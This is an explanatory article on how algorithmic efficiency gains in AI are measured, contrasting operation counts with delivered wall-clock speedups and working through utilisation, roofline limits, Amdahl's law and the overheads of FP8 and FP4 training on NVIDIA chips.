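# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains in AI: operation counts and delivered speed

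## What is an algorithmic efficiency gain, and in what units can it be measured?

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computation and partly because they find methods that achieve more with the same computation. An *algorithmic efficiency gain* is an improvement in method that allows a model of the same quality to be trained with fewer resources. The term also covers inference, the running of a finished model, where a gain means producing equally good answers with fewer resources. Forecasters multiply these gains by the growth in computing hardware to estimate how quickly AI will advance.

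"Resources" can mean several things. A researcher may count the arithmetic operations in a training run, while the company that pays for the run cares more about chip-hours (one chip occupied for one hour), electricity, or the bill. Hernandez and Brown count operations in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), although they write that institutions generally care about dollars in the end. They found that by 2019 the best method could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses the same unit, defining algorithmic efficiency by the compute budget that a given level of performance requires, and restates the result as a 97.7% reduction.

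Operation counts depend on the model and the training method and hardly at all on the machine, so researchers can use them to compare runs from different years on different chips. Hernandez and Brown also chose them because arithmetic, rather than memory or communication between chips, usually limited speed in their own research. That was an observation about one research setting in 2020, and how well operation counts track speed elsewhere depends on how far arithmetic is the main limit there too.

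Their paper also gives two results for a harder target, the accuracy of a later classifier called ResNet-50. The number of operations needed to reach it fell tenfold. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest in fast and cheap training, cut the cost of reaching it from 2,323 dollars to 12.60 dollars, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The drop in cost reflects newer chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips as well as better algorithms. The two figures also cover different periods, so their ratio would not be useful.

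### Operations, number formats and chips

An *operation*, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. People often confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOP/s, the rate of operations per second.

Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic multiplying large tables of numbers, so their operations are fairly easy to count. A network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains. Training takes about 6N per token because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations as processing the token. These estimates leave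 out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for Google's MaxText training library, puts attention at around 10% of all operations for sequences of 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% for 128,000, so the estimates are far too low for very long texts.

*Numerical precision* is the number of bits a computer uses to store and compute a value. The BF16 format uses 16 bits, which allow 65,536 distinct patterns. FP8 uses 8 bits, which allow 256, and FP4 uses 4, which allow 16. *Quantisation* converts numbers to a format with fewer bits, nearly always with some rounding. It makes a model smaller (10 billion parameters take 20 gigabytes in BF16 and 10 in FP8) and, on chips with suitable circuits, allows more arithmetic per second. Neither benefit appears in an operation count, because a multiplication counts as one operation in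 both FP8 and BF16.

*Peak throughput* is the highest number of operations per second that a chip's specification lists for a given precision. For the H100, a common data-centre chip, NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. According to a footnote, both figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data, and the peaks without it are half as high, or about 990 trillion in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Readers therefore need to check whether a figure of 1,979 trillion is for BF16 with sparsity or FP8 without it.

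The datasheet also lists the chip's *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which it can move data between its main memory and its arithmetic units, as 3.35 terabytes per second. This rate does not depend on the number format. The H100 therefore takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once, during which its arithmetic units could in principle perform about 24 trillion BF16 operations. If a program does less arithmetic than that on the data, the units are idle for part of the time.

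No real job runs at peak throughput. *Utilisation* is the rate at which a job completes the operations it needs, divided by the peak throughput of its chips. Engineers usually write it as MFU, for "model FLOPs utilisation". MaxText gives an equivalent definition, the theoretically shortest time for a training step divided by the measured time. A job at 25% utilisation would run four times faster at 100%.

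Published utilization values are well below 100%. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*, which promotes the company's own chips, lists 21% for training GPT-3, 32% for Gopher and 46% for PaLM, three large language models of the early 2020s. Google's benchmark runs reached 44% to 56%, but they used synthetic data and did not train any model to completion.

The definition of MFU counts the operations a job *needs*, which can be fewer than the chips perform. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and compute them again later. MFU excludes this repeated work because it doesn't advance the training. One set of older measurements had included it, so Google multiplied the figures by 0.75 to correct them. Because MFU excludes repeated work, a higher MFU for the same model on the same chips always means a faster run.

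### The compute multiplier

If an old method reaches some level of quality with C operations and a new method reaches the same level with C/f, then f is the new method's *compute multiplier*, or *compute-equivalent gain*. A multiplier of 3 means that the old method needs three times as much computation to match the new one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write f as a function of C, because some methods gain more in larger runs.

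Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, approach the same quantity from the other side. They studied improvements that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that has the same compute C and also the improvement.
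3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

This version holds the budget fixed and lets quality rise, whereas Gundlach and colleagues hold quality fixed and let the budget fall. If f is the same at every scale, the two versions give the same number. Otherwise, each figure applies only to the run size at which it was measured.

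*Effective compute* is physical computation times the compute multiplier. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the physical computation in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years, which multiplies out to a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They present this as the more speculative part of their paper, because the 25 comes from image classification and most of the largest experiments of 2018 were on other tasks.

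The measured gain also depends on the baseline. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, but in Hernandez and Brown's re-run, it was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If the original run had stopped at that point, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The definition allows C to be measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars, and the measured gain can be quite different depending on the unit. Hernandez and Brown list lower precision, higher chip utilisation and better low-level code among the gains that their figure omits. Gundlach and colleagues give FlashAttention as an example of what operation counts miss. This method of computing attention reduces training time and energy but leaves the operation count unchanged, so its compute multiplier is exactly 1.

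### From operations to time

One identity connects the units:

**time = operations / (number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation)**

MaxText's documentation uses this formula to predict how long a training run will take. The formula follows from the definition of utilisation, so it holds for every job, provided that it uses the same peak throughput as the utilisation figure. Computer architects have long used a similar breakdown, the "iron law" of processor performance, in which a program's running time is the number of instructions, times the clock cycles per instruction, times the duration of a cycle. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the iron law to Google's fleet of AI chips and also accounts for the time a job spends not running. It separately measures how often a job has all the chips it needs at once, and how much of that time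 the job makes progress. A utilisation figure calculated from the length of a training step omits these delays.

Now compare an old and a new method on the same number of chips. Write the identity once for each and divide the old time by the new. The number of chips cancels, and what remains is a product of three ratios:

**delivered speedup = (old operations / new operations) × (new peak / old peak) × (new utilisation / old utilisation)**

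The *delivered speedup* is the reduction in measured wall-clock time on stated hardware, for a model of equal quality. A *speedrun*, a public contest to train a model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware, measures it directly. The *nominal speedup* is the speedup implied by operation counts or peak throughput alone, assuming that utilisation does not change.

Suppose a developer trains a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using 1,000 H100s in BF16. This takes 6 × 10²² operations. A new method cuts the operations needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 1.5. It also switches the arithmetic to FP8, which doubles the chips' peak speed, but utilisation falls from 45% to 29%.

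| | Old method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 10²² | 4 × 10²² | 1.5 |
| Peak per chip, operations per second | 990 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 2 |
| Utilisation | 45% | 29% | 0.64 |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 37.4 hours | 19.4 hours | 1.9 |

The nominal speedup is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which would have finished the run in about 12.5 hours. The delivered speedup is 1.5 × 2 × 0.64, or about 1.9. The change of format alone gives a speedup of 2 × 0.64, or about 1.3, instead of the 2 in the specification. If utilisation had dropped to 22.5%, FP8 would have given no speedup.

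The compute multiplier in this example is 1.5, which already includes any harm from rounding. If FP8 makes the model slightly worse, the developer has to train longer to reach the old quality, and the extra operations lower the multiplier. Chip-hours fall by the same factor as time, from about 37,400 to 19,400. The cost also falls by that factor if the price of a chip-hour stays the same. Energy use falls by that factor only if the chips draw the same power in both runs.

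Gains from separate algorithmic changes don't necessarily multiply, unlike the three ratios, which multiply exactly because they come from an identity. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements that they had first measured one at a time, they found a total gain of a factor of 7.9, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7. The whole shortfall is in the ratio of operations, so differences between chips don't explain any of it.

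How a speedup is divided between peak and utilisation depends partly on convention. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, always divides by the chip's BF16 peak. By that convention, the new run in the example has a utilisation of 58%, the ratio of peaks is 1, and utilisation appears to have risen by a factor of 1.29. The delivered speedup is still 1.9. Choosing a peak is harder for real runs because they mix formats. According to NVIDIA's description of the H100's architecture, the chip switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic and converts numbers between the two in each layer of the model. A doubling of the peak is then an upper limit on what the format can contribute.

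The decomposition does not give the physical reason why utilisation, measured against the peak of the format in use, should fall when that peak doubles. Nor does it settle which of the ratios a forecast should call "algorithmic", and researchers disagree about this. Hernandez and Brown count only the ratio of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists low precision and better hardware utilisation as algorithmic innovations, alongside new architectures. The gain in peak throughput is the hardest to assign, because it requires both a training method that tolerates FP8 and a chip with FP8 circuits. A forecaster who credits this gain to algorithms and also takes hardware growth from the FP8 figures in new chip specifications counts the same factor of 2 twice.

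## Why does halving the number of bits not halve the time?

To multiply numbers, a chip fetches them from memory and then does the arithmetic. Halving the number of bits can halve the time for both steps, but only for data that the program stores in the smaller format and arithmetic that the chip performs in it. Training and inference include other steps that keep their old format, and large jobs also spend time sending data between chips. These parts take as long as before, so they take up a larger share of the run, and utilisation falls.

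### The roofline model

Engineers estimate which limit applies with the *roofline model*, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed for ordinary processors. It gives a lower bound on the time that a step of a program needs:

**time ≥ the larger of (operations / peak throughput) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)**

The lower bound uses the larger time rather than the sum because a chip can fetch the next batch of data while it computes on the current one. Without any overlap, the step would take the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the lower bound (*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025).

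*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations a step performs per byte moved to or from main memory. A chip's *ridge point* is the intensity at which arithmetic and memory transfers take the same time, and it equals the chip's peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic limits the speed of steps above the ridge point, while memory bandwidth limits those below it, so a faster multiplier does not speed up the latter.

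NVIDIA lists the H100 at 989 trillion BF16 operations per second and 3.35 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. FP8 doubles the peak operation rate but not the bandwidth, which raises the ridge point to about 590.

Williams and colleagues described a similar shift between two AMD processors with the same socket and peak memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak throughput, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that did one operation per byte gained nothing from the extra arithmetic throughput.

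Real programs often fall well short of the model's limit. Williams and colleagues drew lower "ceilings" under the roofline for programs that lack particular optimisations. For the older AMD processor, the ceiling fell from 17.6 billion operations per second to 8.8 billion if additions and multiplications were out of balance, and to 2.2 billion if the program also issued too few instructions in parallel. Even well-tuned matrix multiplication on an H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of the specified peak, according to How To Scale Your Model.

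### The arithmetic intensity of matrix multiplication

Suppose a program multiplies m tokens by a weight matrix with D rows and K columns, and stores every value in b bytes. The multiplication takes 2mDK operations. The chip has to read the weights (bDK bytes), read the tokens' values (bmD bytes) and write the results (bmK bytes). If m is much smaller than D and K, the weights make up nearly all the traffic, so

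**arithmetic intensity ≈ 2mDK / bDK = 2m / b**

Switching from BF16 to FP8 halves the bytes per value, b, from 2 to 1, so the intensity for m tokens doubles from about m to about 2m operations per byte. The H100's ridge point also doubles, so it needs about 295 tokens in either format before arithmetic becomes the limit. *How To Scale Your Model* shows that the threshold also barely changes on Google's TPU v5e, from 240 tokens in BF16 to 243 with 8-bit integers.

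The following table applies the roofline to an H100 and an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix. The times are in microseconds and include the traffic for the tokens' values.

| Tokens and format | Arithmetic | Memory | Least possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens, BF16 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 32 tokens, FP8 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4,096 tokens, BF16 | 556 | 80 | 556 |
| 4,096 tokens, FP8 | 278 | 40 | 278 |
| 400 tokens, BF16 | 54 | 44 | 54 |
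| 400 tokens, FP8 arithmetic on data stored in BF16 | 27 | 44 | 44 |

The step is limited by memory with 32 tokens and by arithmetic with 4,096, but the time halves in both cases because the whole step has moved to FP8. Halving the bits can therefore halve the time for a single large matrix multiplication. In the last two rows, the program keeps its data in 16 bits and converts the numbers just before multiplying them. Memory traffic stays the same, and the speedup is only 1.2. Using 8-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic halves the memory traffic for the weights but leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

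The value of m varies a lot between jobs. In training, a chip may process thousands of tokens at once. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time, so m is roughly the number of conversations the chip serves together. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *FengHuang* that the language model Qwen3 needs about 100 times more bytes per operation when it writes than when it reads a prompt.

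Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also lower the intensity. Li and colleagues note that models such as DeepSeek-V3 leave up to 95% of their parameters inactive. If only 5% of the tokens reach a given weight matrix, the chip must process about 5,900 tokens together for that matrix to receive 295.

Some multiplications also don't benefit from a larger batch. If every item in the batch needs its own matrix, the chip uses each matrix only once. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates an intensity of about 2 operations per byte for this case with 8-bit values, regardless of batch size. Attention has this problem when a model generates text, because each conversation has its own stored data. Using fewer bits still helps, but only to the extent that it shrinks that data.

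### Steps that a faster multiplier does not help

A language model performs many simpler steps between its matrix multiplications. Normalisation rescales the values for each token to a standard size. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Both do little arithmetic on each value. *Arithmetic Intensity*, a glossary entry from the AI vendor ZeroEntropy, puts them at 1 to 3 operations per byte.

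Normalisation and softmax don't use the matrix multipliers. They run on the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, which on an H100 reach only 66 trillion operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for the matrix units in BF16, according to *How to Think About GPUs*. Dividing 66 trillion by the memory bandwidth gives a ridge point of about 20 operations per byte for these units. Normalisation and softmax perform only 1 to 3 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits their speed even on the slower units.

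The 4,096 tokens in the table each have 8,192 values in BF16. To normalise them, the chip reads 67 megabytes and writes 67 megabytes, which takes at least 40 microseconds. In BF16, the matrix multiplication and the normalisation together take 556 + 40 = 596 microseconds. If only the multiplication moves to FP8, they take 278 + 40 = 318 microseconds. The speedup is 1.87, and the normalisation's share of the time rises from 7% to 13%. Speeding up the normalisation as well would require storing its inputs and outputs in fewer bits.

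A program can also avoid memory traffic by *fusing* steps, or doing several while the data are still on the chip. FlashAttention gets its speed this way. The roofline model includes only the bytes that move to or from main memory, so fusion raises the arithmetic intensity without changing the number of operations.

The optimiser update, which adjusts the parameters after each batch of training data, has an even lower intensity. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If all values have 32 bits, the chip moves 28 bytes per parameter (four numbers read and three written) and performs roughly 14 operations, or half an operation per byte. A faster matrix multiplier does not speed up this step, but the step may not matter much. For a model of 10 billion parameters, the update moves 280 gigabytes and would take one H100 about 84 milliseconds, while the matrix arithmetic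 for a batch of a million tokens would take the same chip about a minute. The update becomes significant when batches are small, or when many chips each repeat the whole update instead of dividing it among themselves.

### Amdahl's law

*Amdahl's law* gives the effect of speeding up only part of a program. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

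**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60% of a program's running time. Doubling its speed cuts that 60% to 30%, so the program takes 70% of its old time, a speedup of 1.43. Quadrupling the speed leaves 55% of the old time, a speedup of 1.82. Even if the multiplications took no time, the other 40% would remain, so no format can give a speedup of more than 2.5.

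| Share of time in matrix multiplication | Speedup if it is 2 times faster | Speedup if it is 4 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.29 | 1.51 | 1.82 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 3.48 | 20 |

Each doubling of matrix multiplication speed yields a smaller overall speedup than the one before. If matrix multiplication initially takes 60% of the run time, the first doubling shortens the run by a factor of 1.43 and the second by only 1.27, because matrix multiplication takes 43% of the time after the first.

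The law also gives a rough estimate of the speedup from a new format, based on a job's utilisation. Nearly all the operations that utilisation counts are in matrix multiplications. If these ran at peak throughput, a job at 45% utilisation would spend 45% of its time on them, and doubling their speed would make the job 1.29 times as fast. Utilisation against the doubled peak would then be 29%, as in the training run worked out earlier. If the multiplications ran at a more realistic 80% of peak, they would take 56% of the time and the job would run 1.39 times as fast.

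Such predictions assume that the rest of the program stays the same, but it may change. Storing intermediate results in 8 bits would speed up some of the memory-limited steps, while converting numbers between formats adds new steps. The law also assumes that the parts run one after another. If the chip was already doing some of the other work during the multiplications, that work can limit the speedup once the multiplications take less time than it does.

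As the graphics chip's work gets faster, the work done elsewhere takes up a larger share of the time. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots. Two of the models were optimised in stages, and switching to lower precision made one 1.6 times faster and the other, GR00T N1.7, 1.8 times faster. In GR00T N1.7, preparing the input on the ordinary processor took 12% of the time before any optimisation and 39% in the fastest version. Speeding up the graphics chip's work alone could make that version at most about 2.6 times faster.

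The Jetson has a very high ridge point. Its specifications list 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,035 trillion in FP4, but a memory bandwidth of only 273 gigabytes per second, so its ridge points are about 950 and 3,800 operations per byte. Xu and colleagues found that memory limited the stages that handle few tokens. But image processing and long prompts reached only 6–42% of the speed that the roofline allows, so the roofline would have predicted their times poorly. They attributed this shortfall to software that did not fuse steps or support low precision.

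### Communication between chips

Large models are spread over many chips. This adds a third lower bound on the time, which is the number of bytes a chip has to send divided by the bandwidth of its links.

How To Scale Your Model explains this with two chips that share one matrix multiplication. Each chip holds half of the D rows of the weight matrix and computes a partial sum for every result. The chips then exchange their partial sums and add them together. Arithmetic and communication both grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so a larger batch doesn't change their ratio. A larger D increases the arithmetic for each partial sum, and on the textbook's example chips, D has to exceed 8,755 before arithmetic takes longer than communication.

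The same calculation can be applied to multiplying the 4,096 tokens by the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix when the work is split across two H100s. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between nearby chips, carries 900 gigabytes per second on an H100, or 450 in each direction. In BF16, each chip needs at least 278 microseconds for its half of the arithmetic and 149 microseconds to send its partial sums. In FP8, the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds, but if the partial sums stay in 16 bits, sending them still takes 149, which is now longer than the arithmetic. The speedup from FP8 is 1.86 if arithmetic and communication overlap perfectly and 1.48 if they don't overlap at all.

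Ridge points for links between chips are much higher than those for memory. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs* lists 2,550 operations per byte for Google's v5p chip and 5,100 for its later Trillium chip when data travel along one dimension of the network. Links between servers are slower still, and they don't always get faster when the chips do. According to *GPUs for LLMs*, a reader's notes on the textbook, NVIDIA's B200 does arithmetic 2.25 times as fast as the H100. If the network between servers stays at 400 gigabytes per second, the batch must therefore grow from 2,475 tokens to 5,625 for arithmetic to remain the limit. One remedy is to connect more chips by fast links, as NVIDIA does in systems that join 72 of them.

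### How bandwidth and arithmetic have changed across chips

The table below compares three generations of NVIDIA chips, using figures without sparsity. The figures for the H100 and Rubin are NVIDIA's own. The B200's 4-bit peak of 9,000 trillion operations per second comes from *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and its 8-bit and 16-bit peaks are a half and a quarter of that. The B200's memory bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second is derived from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production*, which described Rubin's originally planned 22 terabytes per second as a 2.8-fold increase.

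| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit peak | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit peak | none | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Ridge point in 16 bits, operations per byte | 295 | 280 | 210 |
| Ridge point in 8 bits | 590 | 560 | 910 |
| Ridge point in 4 bits | none | 1,130 | 1,820 |

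Whether memory bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic depends on the number format. Li and colleagues, writing before Rubin, reported that bandwidth had fallen relative to 16-bit arithmetic over successive generations. In the table, however, the 16-bit ridge point is lower for Rubin than for the H100, so Rubin has more bandwidth per 16-bit operation. But developers who move to the fastest format on each new chip see the ridge point rise from 590 to 1,130 and then 1,820. From the H100 to Rubin, their arithmetic gets nearly 18 times faster, while memory bandwidth grows by a factor of 5.7. NVLink bandwidth grows by a factor of 3.3, from 900 to 3,000 gigabytes per second, according to the figures in Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin*.

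For matrix multiplication itself, smaller formats made up for the higher ridge points on the first two chips by shrinking the data. SemiAnalysis multiplied peak throughput by the number of bits, divided by bandwidth, and found that the result hardly changed from the H100's generation to the B200's in most formats. By the formula above, both chips need about 280 to 295 tokens per weight matrix in every format they support. But on Rubin, the threshold rises from about 210 tokens in 16 bits to about 455 in 8 or 4 bits, because its 8-bit peak is 4.4 times its 16-bit peak while the data shrink only by half.

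On Rubin, halving the bits can give a nominal speedup of 4.4 times. Suppose a program spends 60% of its time on 16-bit matrix multiplication that is limited by arithmetic and remains so in smaller formats. By Amdahl's law, moving to 8 bits makes the program 1.86 times faster, and utilisation falls to 43% of its old value. Moving from 8 to 4 bits doubles the peak but makes the program only 1.15 times faster.

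A chip's listed bandwidth can also change before the chip reaches customers. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported that NVIDIA had lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. The listed 4-bit inference peak stayed the same, so the 4-bit ridge point rose by about 15%, from 1,590 to 1,820 operations per byte. A forecast based on peak throughput would not reflect this change.

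When two chips use the same number format, the ratio of their delivered speeds can be close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths. SemiAnalysis compared the B200 with the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, on a large language model. In FP8, the B200 has 2.27 times the arithmetic throughput, 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and 1.38 times the cost. At 80 tokens per second for each user, the B200 delivered 1.22 times the performance per dollar. Multiplying by the cost ratio gives a speedup of 1.68, almost exactly the ratio of the memory bandwidths.

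Even with enough bandwidth from main memory, other parts of the chip can fall behind the multipliers. Softmax needs one exponential for each attention score. Each score also takes 512 operations of matrix multiplication in a common design where each attention unit works with 128 values per token. *How to Think About GPUs* estimates that each of the B200's matrix units performs about 2,048 16-bit operations per clock cycle, so the four units in each processing core can handle about 16 scores per cycle. According to *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a core in the closely related GB200 computes 16 exponentials per cycle, so the two rates already match at 16 bits. Faster multiplication in 8 or 4 bits would leave the multipliers idle while the exponentials finish. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reduces this problem by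 replacing exact exponentials with an approximation that takes less work.

NVIDIA's B300, the successor to the GB200, computes exponentials twice as fast and has a 50% higher 4-bit peak. On sequences of 32,768 tokens, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* measured attention at 2,945 trillion operations per second on the B300 and 2,998 trillion on the GB200. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the small on-chip memory that holds intermediate results, which is 256 kilobytes per core on both chips. The B300 in the test also had slightly fewer cores and a slightly lower maximum clock rate. Adjusting for both would put it about 2% ahead.

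## What do number conversion and memory layout cost?

During training, most values start out in 16 or 32 bits, so a program has to convert them before it can multiply them in 8 bits. Conversion takes little arithmetic but moves a lot of data, and a program that works in BF16 throughout avoids it. FP8 also has stricter rules about the order of data in memory, which can force the program to make extra copies.

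### One multiplication, step by step

The most common FP8 format, E4M3, represents positive values from about 0.002 to 448. *1.5x faster MoE training with custom MXFP8 kernels* (Sul, 2025), an engineering post from the software company Cursor, gives the example of the weights 0.0001, 0.0005 and −0.0007, which would all round to zero. Programs therefore enlarge the values before converting them and store a *scaling factor* that restores their true size. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025) writes this as x = s · p, where p is the low-precision value and s is the scaling factor shared by a block of values.

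To multiply two BF16 matrices in FP8, a program goes through seven steps:

| Step | Traffic to and from main memory |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the largest absolute value among those that share a factor | Reads 2 bytes per value |
| 2. Divide it by 448 to get the scaling factor | None |
| 3. Divide each value by the factor and round it to FP8 | Reads 2 bytes per value again, unless the values are still on the chip |
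| 4. Store the FP8 values and the factors | Writes 1 byte per value, plus the factors |
| 5. Multiply | Reads 1 byte per value, plus the factors |
| 6. Add up the products in higher precision | None |
| 7. Rescale the sums and store them in BF16 | Writes 2 bytes per result |

A BF16 multiplication needs neither the first four steps nor the rescaling. Sul estimates how long the conversion takes for a batch of 131,072 tokens and a weight matrix of 7,168 by 2,048 on a B200. The multiplication itself takes 1.16 milliseconds at the 3,300 trillion FP8 operations per second that Cursor measured. Converting both matrices moves 2.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.44 milliseconds, or almost 40% of the multiplication time. Making a second, transposed copy of the tokens' values for later use raises this to 76%.

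The 76% figure for conversion time is too high for a whole layer, because the second copy is used in a different multiplication. Training a layer takes three multiplications of equal size, one for the layer's output and two in the *backward pass*, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Cursor's multiplications ran at about 2,750 trillion operations per second in FP8 with block scaling and about 1,525 trillion in BF16. At those speeds, all three take 4.2 milliseconds in FP8 and 7.6 in BF16, a speedup of 1.8. Converting each of the three matrices twice adds about 1.1 milliseconds to the FP8 time and lowers the speedup to 1.4.

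How long conversion takes relative to multiplication also depends on the shape of the matrices. A weight matrix four times as wide requires four times as much multiplication, but the tokens' values take no longer to convert, so Sul's 40% would fall to about 10%. Mixture-of-experts models have many narrow weight matrices, one set for each "expert" sub-network, so conversion takes longer relative to multiplication in these models. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that conversion can take nearly 20% of the multiplication time on the H800, a variant of the H100.

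### What fusion saves

A *kernel* is a program that the chip runs as one unit, usually reading its inputs from main memory and writing its results back. If conversion has its own kernel, the preceding kernel writes 2 bytes per value, and the conversion kernel then reads those 2 bytes and writes 1. Fusing the two kernels leaves only the final 1-byte write, which cuts this memory traffic from 5 bytes per value to 1.

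*Every Attention Matters* fused number conversion and SiLU, a simple function that models apply between matrix multiplications, into one kernel. This cut the kernel's total memory traffic from about 8 bytes per value to 4. In *FP8-Flow-MoE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) fused conversion with a related function, SwiGLU. Their fused kernel took almost exactly as long as SwiGLU alone.

NVIDIA went further and fused both the function and the conversion into the preceding matrix multiplication. *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* reports that these kernels achieve speedups of up to 1.3 times in the forward pass and 2.1 times in the backward pass. In the company's own tests, whole training runs were up to 8% faster on DeepSeek-V3 and up to 93% faster on GPT-OSS. These figures don't isolate the effect of fusion, because the new kernels also stop the GPU from waiting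 for the CPU.

Fusion works best when few values share a scaling factor. If a whole matrix shares one, the program must read every value before it can convert the first. In the talk *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell*, Wehrstedt, a researcher at Meta, points out that with blocks of 32, the program can find the largest value and convert the block in a single pass. Earlier programs avoided the extra pass by estimating the scaling factor from previous training steps, which Wehrstedt describes as complex and prone to overflow. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has a scaling factor for each block and another for the whole matrix, so NVIDIA's fused kernel still writes its output in BF16, together with the largest value. This saves one pass over the data but leaves the conversion for later.

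### Why finer scaling is more accurate and slower

Suppose one value in a matrix is 100 and most of the others are near 0.0001. If the whole matrix shares one scaling factor, that factor can be at most 4.48 before the 100 exceeds the range of FP8. The small values become about 0.00045 and round to zero. If each block of 32 values has its own factor, only the 31 values that share a block with the 100 are lost.

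The price is extra work during the multiplication. Each result is a sum of products, and the program can rescale a sum only if all its terms share the same factors:

**result = sum over blocks of (factor of A × factor of B × sum of the low-precision products in the block)**

The program rescales each finished sum once when there is one scaling factor per matrix or per row, but with smaller blocks it must rescale a partial sum after every block. The numbers below are for the 7,168 products in Sul's example.

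| Values that share a factor | Average bits per value, including the factor | Rescalings per result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix or row, FP8 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 128, FP8 with 32-bit factors | 8.25 | 56 |
| 32, MXFP8 with 8-bit factors | 8.25 | 224 |
| 16, NVFP4 with 8-bit factors | 4.5 | 448 |

MXFP8 is an industry-standard format whose scale factors are always powers of two. In NVFP4, the scale factors add an eighth to the size of the data, so going from MXFP8 to NVFP4 reduces memory traffic by a factor of 1.83 instead of 2.

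FP4 training may need extra steps to keep the model accurate. Hu and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of these steps in a simulator. Some of the methods they review, such as those that remove outliers by decomposing the matrix, can't be fused into another kernel. In their tests, the best trade-offs between accuracy and overhead came from lower-overhead methods, including random rounding and a transformation that spreads outliers over neighbouring values.

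### Block scaling on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, have no hardware support for block scaling. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that Hopper's FP8 instruction accepts no scaling factors, so the program has to apply them separately on the general-purpose arithmetic units. With blocks of 32, rescaling takes 1/32 as many operations as the matrix multiplication, but by Sul's figures the general-purpose units are 33 times slower than the matrix units, so rescaling would take 1.03 times as long as the multiplication.

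Blocks of 128 reduce this to about a quarter of the multiplication time, and Hopper can rescale one partial sum while it multiplies the next block. Hopper's matrix units add up FP8 products with only 13 or 14 fractional bits, so DeepSeek-V3's developers moved the partial sums to 32-bit registers every 128 values to preserve precision. Their scaling blocks are also 128 values long, so the program can rescale when it moves the sums.

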